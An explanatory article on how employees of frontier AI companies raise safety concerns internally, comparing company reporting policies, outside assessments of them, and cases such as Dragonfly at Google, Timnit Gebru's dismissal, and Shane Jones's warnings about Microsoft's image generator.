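# Internal records, escalation and cross-company accountability among AI lab employees, compared with public whistleblowing

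## What internal accountability is and how it differs from whistleblowing

Internal accountability at an AI company is the set of ways employees can hold their employer responsible for a safety problem without first going to the government or the press. An employee can raise the problem with a manager, use a hotline, write to the board, keep a dated record of events, or speak to an outside organisation that the company allows to examine its models. Whistleblowing in the popular sense starts when someone takes the information outside the company. The subject matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because few outsiders can see how they test a model before releasing it.

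Suppose an engineer learns that her company plans to release a model before its testers have finished the safety checks it promised. Telling her manager, or anyone else in the company up to the board, is internal reporting. If her manager dismisses the concern and she goes to the head of research, that is escalation, which means taking a concern to a higher level after a lower one has failed to resolve it. The note she writes that evening, with the date, the names and the manager's reasons, is a contemporaneous record, and a year later it will probably be stronger evidence than her memory. Telling a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public is external whistleblowing. Demoting her for any of this would be retaliation. Her legal remedy depends on whether she made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law protects because of what it contains, who received it and what she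 reasonably believed.

Many researchers would call an employee a whistleblower even if she never went past her manager. *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), the Ethics Resource Center's analysis of a survey of American employees, often uses "reporter" and "whistleblower" interchangeably and argues that they are essentially the same people. That seems right about the people, but the acts still differ. An internal report leaves both the information and the decision with the company, while an external one gives at least the information to someone the company does not control.

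### Who can receive a concern

An employee of an AI company has roughly seven kinds of recipient to choose from, listed here from the nearest to the most distant.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | What the employee gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Change the plan the same day, pass the concern up, or drop it | Anonymity, and control over how the manager retells the concern |
| Reporting channel (a hotline, web form or named officer, with rules on who reads and investigates reports) | Open a file, assign an investigator, and keep the reporter's name from the managers involved | Control over pace and scope; in a small team the details alone may give the reporter away |
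| Safety committee | Weigh technical evidence, and delay a release if the company has given it that power | Privacy among senior colleagues, some of whom may have backed the plan |
| Board | Overrule or replace executives, or hire outside investigators | The goodwill of every manager the employee has bypassed |
| Approved outside evaluator (an independent organisation with access to the company's models or records) | Test the claim and report its findings, within the terms of its access | Control over the information, and the cover of company approval if the conversation strays beyond those terms |
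| Regulator | Demand documents, question witnesses and impose penalties, where it has a law to enforce | A quiet settlement, and usually the employer's trust |
| Press | Publish, and so bring pressure from customers, investors and legislators | Control over the story, and often legal protection |

The powers in the middle rows vary between companies. One safety committee may be able to hold back a release, while another can only advise on it. An employee needs to know what powers a committee has before she relies on it.

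Lawmakers have often written a similar order into statute. Chalouat, Carrión-Crespo and Licata (2019), in *Law and practice on protecting whistle-blowers*, a working paper for the International Labour Office, found a general trend towards putting internal reporting first. British law protects disclosures in tiers, with a higher threshold at each tier. Under the European Commission's 2018 proposal for a whistleblower directive, whistleblowers would report first to the company, then to the authorities, and to the public only if nobody had acted on earlier reports or the danger was imminent or irreversible. But employees in the United States, Australia and France may report outside the company first, according to IZA World of Labor, which summarises labour research for policymakers.

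In practice, employees usually report first to management. In the Ethics Resource Center survey, 56 percent of first reports went to the employee's direct supervisor and 26 percent to higher management. Hotlines received 5 percent, and people outside the company 3 percent. The survey did not list boards, safety committees or outside evaluators separately, so it doesn't show how often reporting to them works.

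British evidence points the same way. For *Whistleblowing* (2013), Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich coded 1,000 calls made to a confidential advice line in 2009 and 2010. 44 percent of callers had raised their concern once and another 39 percent twice, so an employer has about two chances to listen. Callers who went to higher management first tended to lose their jobs more often. Those who started with a regulator were dismissed less often but faced more informal reprisals, such as ostracism, so reprisals did not grow steadily worse the further callers took their concern. People mostly call an advice line when things are already going badly, so these patterns describe troubled cases, not British workplaces in general.

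### How whistleblowers usually begin

Two documents come closest to supporting the widely repeated claim that over 83 percent of whistleblowers report internally, but both measure something narrower.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards for tips about securities fraud. SEC (2017), its annual report, states that "almost 83 percent" of the award recipients who were current or former employees of the company in question had either reported internally before going to the agency or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. That percentage describes fewer than thirty people. The agency had received over 22,000 tips since 2011 and had rewarded 46 people, about 62 percent of them insiders. These insiders also had a reason to report internally, because the agency can raise an award for someone who did.

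In the Ethics Resource Center survey, 83 percent of people who reported misconduct told their supervisor at some point, but most of them never reported it outside the company. The 18 percent of reporters who eventually did are more relevant here, and 84 percent of them had tried internally first. Only 2 percent of all reporters went outside and never told their employer.

The popular claim is therefore about right for American business, though the evidence for it differs from what its wording suggests. It is also getting old, because the SEC dropped the internal-reporting figure from its annual report for fiscal 2022, an omission the law review article *Going Darker* criticised. The last value, which JD Supra gives for 2021, was more than 75 percent.

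For AI there is only a collection of six named and sixteen anonymous cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2026), which supports AI insiders and campaigns for better reporting policies. AIWI found that most of the named AI and technology whistleblowers had reported internally first, and that most cases then went to regulators. A collection like this will tend to miss employees whose managers fixed the problem or who gave up after a single conversation.

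### Why AI companies are a hard case

Whistleblower law developed to address fraud, corruption and breaches of safety rules. An engineer who thinks her company's test for dangerous capabilities is too weak may have no broken rule to point to. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Legislators have since narrowed the gap by including whistleblower protections aimed at AI companies in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. But legislators still have to specify which harms such laws cover, and experts disagree about which harms are likely.

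Successful SEC tipsters tended to have specific evidence. They named the people involved, supplied documents or explained where to find them, and sometimes identified particular transactions. An AI safety concern may not rest on evidence this specific. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. He also separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy the system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An employee who wants to prove a point about a model's behaviour will often need this other confidential information and may find it hard to leave out trade secrets.

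AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so a warning that damages the company can also cost the person who gives it money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Financial security, on the other hand, may make people more likely to report. In the American survey, 78 percent of employees whose finances had become more secure over two years reported the misconduct they saw, against 57 percent of those whose finances had become less secure. A researcher with savings and several job offers is in a better position to speak than one whose wealth consists of shares she cannot yet sell, even if she is paid well.

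Internal accountability and whistleblowing matter more because outsiders mostly cannot find the problems on their own. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation as partial remedies. Katyal had reached a similar view from a civil rights perspective in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from around 2019. Because companies treat their algorithms as property, courts often accept this, and legislators were reluctant to act, she looked to codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblowers inside the industry. The campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* goes further, arguing that employees may be the only people in a position to notice a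 dangerous development.

### The case for staying inside, and the case against

The most obvious advantage of an internal report is speed. A manager can postpone a launch in an afternoon, while a regulator has to open a case, obtain documents and learn the subject, and by then the public may have been using the model for months. Colleagues also have the technical context to tell a real fault from a misread result, and they can ask for more experiments if the evidence is incomplete, whereas a journalist usually has to take the employee's word or find a second source.

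Influence is harder to assess. An employee who keeps her job can object to later decisions as well as this one, and her objections may carry more weight because she stayed. But this only helps if she continues to object. If she keeps saving her credibility for a more important dispute, she may never use it, and outsiders can't tell her apart from an employee who has no influence.

The sensitivity of some information is a strong reason to report AI concerns internally rather than publicly. A report might describe a security flaw, or a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and publishing it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Inside the company, the employee can show everything. But companies have also invoked secrecy to protect commercial information. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections,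 arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. A regulator with secure procedures could receive most of the same material safely, so sensitivity is a much stronger reason to avoid the press than to avoid government.

The main objection to relying on internal routes is that the company judges its own conduct. The people who weigh the concern may have made the decision themselves, and may own shares whose value depends on it. Among the callers whom Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich studied, the most common result of raising a concern was that nobody acted on it. Sixty percent of callers mentioned no response from management to them personally. Of the rest, 33 percent suffered formal reprisals such as demotion or suspension after a first attempt, and 24 percent lost their jobs. The chance of any investigation rose from 20 percent at the first attempt to 52 percent at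 the third, but dismissals among those who had a response also rose, to 32 percent. Investigations may have become more common partly because people with strong evidence are more likely to try three times.

Companies can punish employees who have raised concerns only internally. SandRidge Energy, an Oklahoma oil and gas company, paid $1.4 million to settle SEC charges that included firing someone for internally questioning how it calculated its reserves, without admitting or denying the findings. Experiences like this lead people to report outside their companies. *Whistleblower Protection* (Harned, 2014) presents the reasons American employees gave for doing so. Of these employees, 45 percent had trusted nobody at work, 40 percent had suffered retaliation after a first internal report, and only 14 percent mentioned the prospect of a substantial reward.

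Distrust exists at AI companies too. In an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees, no respondent was confident that their company would understand their concerns or act on them. The unanimity suggests that the respondents were few or like-minded, so the survey is better evidence that distrust exists than that it is widespread.

An internal report also alerts managers, who can then fix the problem but can also alter or remove evidence. The European proposal therefore let employees go straight to the authorities where an internal report could jeopardise an investigation. AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they raise anything, even internally, because their protection depends on what they have signed and what they have already said.

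Internal reporting and whistleblowing can support each other. A manager who knows that an employee could lawfully go to a regulator has a reason to take her seriously, and a regulator will want to know whether the company had a chance to address the concern. Saunders argues for principles under which nobody has to trust the company to handle a concern by itself. If that is right, internal reporting works best when employees can also report outside the company, and a company that blocks outside reporting weakens its own internal channels.

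### Three tests of effectiveness

Cases differ so much that comparing them requires some fixed questions. Three will do most of the work.

A complaint counts as effective only if it changes the company's decision, for example by leading it to delay a release, add a safeguard, or drop a plan. A meeting or a letter of thanks does not count. This standard is stricter than the "company impact" that AIWI found in all of its named cases. It can be hard to tell whether a complaint caused a change, since companies change plans for many reasons and rarely credit a complaint.

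A record is usable if it has a date, states specific facts, and remains within reach of someone who could later act on it, such as a director, an investigator or a court. A message in a system that only the company controls may not meet these conditions, nor may a private copy that the employee had no right to take.

An employee who raises a concern can lose their job, pay or shares, and their health and standing can suffer too. Sixteen percent of the British callers had a health problem that they put down to raising their concern.

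Internal reports often pass one of these tests and fail another. An ignored memo fails the first test but may still pass the second, and it can matter years later. Shane Jones, who warned Microsoft that its AI image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, does well on the first and third tests because Microsoft changed the product and AIWI still listed him as working there in March 2026. But he went to the public and to regulators before the case was over, so it is hard to know what his internal reports would have achieved alone.

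## How company reporting channels work

A company sets up a reporting channel so that employees can raise concerns their manager doesn't want to hear. The stages are much the same everywhere. Someone receives the report, decides what kind of problem it describes, and assigns a person to investigate. OpenAI has published a more detailed policy than any other frontier developer, so its process is the easiest to follow from beginning to end.

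### One report from start to finish

Suppose the engineer whose company plans to release a model with unfinished safety checks is covered by the policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January. OpenAI prefers that employees first raise safety concerns in ordinary project discussions, because judging them takes a lot of technical context. But she can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service for anonymous reports that OpenAI (2026) introduced in April 2024.

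Almost anyone who works for OpenAI can use these routes, but the company asks contractors to report suspected misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That employer may want to keep OpenAI as a client, so it might not pass the report on.

If the engineer reports anonymously, OpenAI can still send her questions through the Integrity Line, and the company states that it can't access the metadata that would identify her. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also forbade staff to try to find out who an anonymous reporter was, but the main text of the new version doesn't include that ban. In a small team, the details of the report may still identify her, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate without them. California law now requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, but such a channel can't solve that problem.

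Compliance then has to classify the concern, which may be the most important decision in the whole process for an AI safety report. OpenAI investigates misconduct, but an "AI Safety Concern" leads to a review that the company does not consider a formal investigation. The engineer's report could be either. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, as a safety concern. So the classification may depend on whether somebody skipped the tests on purpose. The engineer probably doesn't know whether they did, and an investigation would be the natural way to find out.

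The review also covers less than she would want. Compliance and technical experts check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that advises those leaders on model risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. They can also end the review if they conclude that the appropriate people have already made a business decision. This process could work very well if the executives had never heard that the tests were unfinished, but if they knew and went ahead anyway, the review may only confirm that they knew.

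There is a reasonable case for this design, since researchers at an AI company often disagree about risk and a compliance officer is in no position to overrule them on whether a model is dangerous. But OpenAI doesn't promise to hold a release until Compliance finishes its review, so the public could be using the model before then.

If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, it checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers who work with Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a policy, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". An accused executive could seriously interfere at this stage, because he may be that manager or that manager's boss. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary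 assessment of the new text, found no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders and no explanation of how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

OpenAI's earlier arrangement was worse because, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out, its reporting channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. But AIWI noted that under the new policy, OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, so an employee who later sues for retaliation may be unable to see what the investigators wrote about her.

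In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades companies on safety, that management had to approve an investigation before it could begin (*Survey Responses*, 2025). That could let an accused executive block the investigation. By November, xAI was telling the institute that its investigators could act independently, even against senior managers (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Both are xAI's own answers, and the company has not published the policy behind them.

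Someone who files a report and hears nothing can't tell whether the investigation is slow or has been abandoned. OpenAI's 2024 policy left feedback to the company's discretion. The company now aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended.

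A remedy has to address both the original problem and any harm to the person who reported it. OpenAI is more specific about harm to the reporter than about fixing the problem. It bars retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and threatens offenders with dismissal. After certain complaints, including those about retaliation and harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Retaliation can easily take longer than that to appear, for instance if it comes at the next round of promotions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives credit for at least 12 months of monitoring, and none of the nine companies it graded earned that credit.

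OpenAI also excludes "performance management" from its definition of retaliation. This is fair to managers, who must still manage employees who have complained, but a manager who wants to punish a critic will probably call it performance management. Employees may also be unable to enforce the ban on retaliation in court. American technology companies can usually dismiss staff at will, and AIWI found no language that makes OpenAI's ban binding beyond what the law already requires.

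An OpenAI employee who disagrees with Compliance's decision has no formal appeal. Compliance can take a safety concern to the board committee, but the 2026 policy gives the employee no way to do so herself. In 2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that employees could report to a director or a board committee. She could still write to the directors, but without any promise about what they would do with the letter. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Google earned any marks for an appeal procedure, with five out of ten. OpenAI's policy does allow her to go to a government body at any point without telling the company first.

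### Anthropic's route for breaches of its own safety policy

Anthropic has three main ways for employees to report AI safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out the tests and safeguards the company promises to apply as its models become more capable. A breach may not be illegal, so employees might not be able to report it through a hotline that only handles legal violations.

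Anthropic published the rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025 and had revised them by March 2026. In the first version, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees report through a platform from an outside vendor, NAVEX, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. The channel also seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate the company's models.

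This channel covers much less than OpenAI's policy, but an investigator can answer its starting question of whether Anthropic did what it had promised in writing. The engineer with the unfinished tests would have a strong case here if the Responsible Scaling Policy required those tests, but she would have to raise her concern elsewhere if they were only a good idea.

An employee who believes that a release broke the rules may be reporting it to the officer who approved the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the May 2025 version of the policy, which made the officer responsible for approving decisions to train or deploy models. Sending such reports to the president helps, provided that the reporter or whoever opens the report notices the conflict. But in that same version Anthropic had promised a way to escalate reports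 about the officer to one or more directors. The president is a senior executive, so she is a weaker safeguard than a director from outside the company.

### Six companies compared

Of the six companies below, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have published a dedicated policy. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, much of the evidence is what the companies told the Future of Life Institute and the scores it gave them. The Microsoft entry comes from the company's safety framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. A dash means these assessments do not settle the point.

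| Company | Who may report, and about what | Who investigates | Retaliation | Reporting outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees, directors and apparently research partners, about breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns the officer | Barred | Authorities; no marks for protecting disclosure to the press |
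| OpenAI | Anyone who works for it or provides services to it, about misconduct or AI safety | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security; Compliance and technical experts review safety concerns | Barred | Authorities, without notice; the press only in limited cases under EU law |
| Google DeepMind | Employees and extended workforce, about legal breaches and a wide range of safety concerns | Staff who can investigate senior managers without approval, by its own account | Barred by Google's Code of Conduct | Authorities, and the press in some cases, by its own account |
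| Meta | Full marks for the range of people covered and for including breaches of its safety framework | Three marks out of ten for an impartial recipient | Barred | Authorities; no marks for protecting disclosure to the press |
| Microsoft | Concerns about its safety framework and how the company applies it | — | Barred | — |
| xAI | Breaches of the law and of its safety framework | Staff who can investigate senior managers without approval, by its own account | Protection promised in its safety framework | Regulators |

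None of the five companies other than Microsoft regularly publishes figures on how many people use its channels or what happens to them. Anthropic came closest when, as AIWI reported, it informally gave some usage information for a review with METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic has also promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, but that promise doesn't commit it to publishing the results.

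The table probably makes the companies look more alike than they are. Almost all of them bar retaliation in writing, and it is easy to tick a box in a survey. Google, for example, has a public Code of Conduct that lists places to report and bars retaliation. But the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) took its details of Google's timetables and investigations from the company's survey answers. Outsiders can't check those answers against Google's internal policies, which are private.

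The Future of Life Institute's scores also call for caution, because they depend partly on how much a company discloses. The institute gives each company up to ten marks on each of 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and awards zero wherever it has no information. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 1.54 in July, and the institute gave it 4.9 in November, after Google had answered the survey. Google seems unlikely to have rebuilt its whole system in four months, so the increase probably reflects, at least in part, the information it provided.

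By the summer of 2026 the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, had scored 8.35 in the July 2025 analysis. Meta had more than doubled its score since November, but the Future of Life Institute said the company undermined its reasonable policy scores by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

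Some marks look wrong. OpenAI's mark for anonymous two-way communication fell from ten the previous November to zero in 2026, although its policy describes such a system. It received full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI could not find one. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single mark. Companies do best on the promises they make to people who report concerns, and worst on checking whether they keep them. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work.

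### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 signatories joined it. AIWI looked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, but not Microsoft, and found that only OpenAI had published its policy. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after a public dispute over its non-disparagement agreements.

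AIWI's campaign text, *AI Companies*, sets out two levels of transparency. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy in enough detail for an outsider to judge it: who is protected, who investigates, how long that takes, and whether employees can enforce their rights. Level 2 requires evidence about results, which could include the number of reports, what the company fixed, how many employees complained of retaliation after reporting, and how many left. AIWI warns that a low number of reports may mean that employees don't trust the channel.

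The companies' concern about trade secrets may justify limiting what employees disclose, but it does not justify hiding the procedure for receiving their complaints. Companies in other industries publish theirs. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google's among the bottom three.

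The companies' reactions varied widely. One sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer about the letter but declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and AIWI credited it for doing so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to documents that Anthropic has not released. Four of the six companies had still not published their policies, according to evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026. Mistral had stated by then that it had a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel,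 but AIWI classes a statement that a policy exists as Level 0.

The best evidence on whether publishing a policy improves it is OpenAI's January 2026 revision, which expanded the document from three pages to 13. AIWI and a group of legal and governance experts had reviewed the old text and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. By AIWI's count, the new text fully or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision before the review arrived, so it is hard to tell how much the review achieved. However, AIWI could review the old policy only because OpenAI had published it.

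### Grades for written promises

In an assessment published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the organisation SaferAI graded twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was "speak-up culture", which in practice meant whether the framework included a safe way for staff to report problems.

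Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent, while almost all the others scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic scored well because it had promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so that score deserves extra caution.

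Stelling and colleagues graded only the wording of the frameworks, so these figures don't rank companies by how safely people can speak up. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising that nobody would retaliate, though its separate policy on raising concerns does promise this. xAI gained marks for promising whistleblower protections to employees who report noncompliance, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, which also covers other policies and survey answers, OpenAI scores more than five times as high as xAI.

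The researchers also did not test whether anybody had used the channels, or what happened to those who did. They acknowledge that companies may not keep their commitments, and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Anthropic's grade is also out of date, since the company replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version in February 2026.

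### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reported that a large share of them did not know of their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which policies are worst at catching. According to at least one former insider, managers were automatically notified when an employee had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, learning how to report could mark someone as a potential critic.

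Like AIWI's survey, this testimony can't show how common such distrust is, because AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or which companies they worked for. The interviewees' expectations also aren't evidence of how the channels work in practice. Still, fear of a channel can stop people using it even when the fear is mistaken. The companies could show whether these views are typical by publishing an anonymised staff survey, as the Future of Life Institute suggests. The Institute's threshold is 70 percent of employees agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

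## What happened when employees raised concerns with managers and executives

In most of the best-known complaints inside AI companies, employees objected in meetings, emails and long documents addressed to their managers rather than through a hotline. These cases are therefore better evidence of how executives react to criticism than of how well formal channels work.

### Jack Poulson and Google's censored search engine

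In August 2018, Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, learned from the press that his employer was secretly building a search engine for China. The project, code-named Dragonfly, would hide results the Chinese government did not want people to see. The Intercept (2018), which broke the story, reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. Poulson worked on improving search, so his own work could have ended up in the product without his knowledge. In an essay for The Intercept (2018), he described what staff then found in Google's source code, including a blacklist containing the phrase "human rights" and software that tied searches to users' phone numbers.

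Poulson asked his managers for an official response, and resigned after a company-wide meeting failed to provide a substantive one. On 20 August he posted his notice, a six-page list of objections, where most of the company could read it. Over his last two weeks he met increasingly senior managers, ending with Jeff Dean, the head of AI research. According to Poulson, Dean argued that Google would censor only a small number of queries, and compared Chinese surveillance to secret court warrants in the United States. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions, so this account gives only Poulson's side.

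None of it persuaded Google to drop the project. Poulson left on 31 August. AIWI quotes him recalling that someone at his exit interview said Google could forgive his politics unless he did something unforgivable, "like speaking to the press". He spoke to the press two weeks later, and then told senators that Google's internal privacy review had failed catastrophically (The Intercept, 2018).

A Google vice president told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Google's own privacy team may have done the most to stop it, though *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine* (Harding, 2019) gave employees and public opinion much of the credit. Engineers had been developing Dragonfly with queries that people in China typed into a website Google owned, without telling the privacy team, which was supposed to review such uses. According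 to two sources in The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), privacy staff confronted the executives in charge, and Google then barred the engineers from using the data. It also moved several groups of them to other work.

In this case, an internal complaint did change a major decision. But the privacy team found out about the data only because The Intercept had reported on it, and Dragonfly's managers had earlier kept privacy and security staff out of key meetings. Executives were also already under pressure from a protest letter signed by more than 1,400 employees and from the US vice president, who had called for an end to the project.

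Poulson chose to resign, although some colleagues had urged him to wait because Google might still reverse its plans. He answered that if he waited, he would have no chance of changing the decision, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact". The privacy team's success depended on people who still worked at Google, which suggests that his colleagues had a point too.

### Timnit Gebru and the disputed Google paper

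Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender, and then objected to how Google treated her for it. The paper argued that the models used a great deal of energy, absorbed racist and abusive text from datasets too large for anyone to check, and produced text fluent enough to fool people. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) noted that Google's search engine already relied on such a model.

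Gebru's account comes from an email she sent to an internal mailing list, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full. She wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. In November 2020, her manager's manager ordered her to retract it by the following week. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but Google would not tell her who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and received only the same order to retract.

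Dean, however, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. The second criticism looks overstated, because the draft cited 128 works and discussed some research on shrinking models and measuring their bias, though it described those efforts as insufficient. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Since June, Google had also required researchers to consult legal and public relations staff before pursuing certain sensitive topics, according to Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company*.

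The two sides also disagree about whether Google fired her. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including an explanation of the review, and had offered to negotiate a leaving date if Google refused. Dean called this a resignation. But in the email ending her employment, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Google said it should end "faster than your email reflects" because of her message to the mailing list. Google therefore chose the date and gave her criticism, or at least how she had expressed it, as the reason, which is much closer to a dismissal. Vice also reported that her own manager did not know of any resignation.

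More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter within days. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Google held an inquiry and kept the findings private, but that Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's departure. Google promised a simpler process for publishing research, and CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* adds that HR staff would review sensitive departures. The company also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, which Grant and Bass (2021) described as an attempt to stabilise them after months of chaos. These changes did not reverse the decision on the paper, and they came only after a public protest, since Gebru's objections inside the company had achieved nothing comparable.

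Gebru lost her job, and lost access to her email before she returned from holiday. Her colleague Margaret Mitchell meanwhile used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, a source told Axios. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for what its spokesperson, quoted by VentureBeat, called "multiple violations of our code of conduct".

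### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023. One of his main worries was that it added harmful content to images even when given ordinary prompts such as "car accident".

He raised his concerns with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and executives in charge of the tool, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. He said the company did not address them and later asked him to take down an open letter about them. Microsoft pointed to its "robust internal reporting channels" in a statement carried by The Durango Herald. CNBC reproduced his results, which supports his findings but does not show how Microsoft treated his reports.

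After about three months of trying internally, Jones took his concerns outside Microsoft. He met Senate staff in February 2024, and on 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board, according to Fortune (2024). Because he wrote to both on the same day, we can't tell from his case how the directors would have responded to a private warning. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, Microsoft later updated some safety features but never took the product off the market.

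Jones kept his job. He may have faced milder consequences than Poulson and Gebru partly because he had asked for better safeguards on a product, whereas Poulson wanted Google to abandon a major project and Gebru wanted to publish research that embarrassed the company.

### Warnings about sexual images at X and xAI

The evidence about X and xAI comes mostly from anonymous sources. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and xAI had built its chatbot, Grok, into the social network. Two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of The Washington Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*). In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold cites a CNN source who said staff had taken concerns to Musk himself, though about inappropriate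 content in general. AIWI attributes warnings about child abuse material to xAI's own safety team, so the accounts differ on which employees spoke up.

X's safety staff had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people.

Musk wanted fewer restrictions on Grok's image generator. One of Gold's sources said he "was really unhappy" about the limits at a meeting shortly before the scandal. In December, xAI merged its editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. xAI answered CNN's questions with an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

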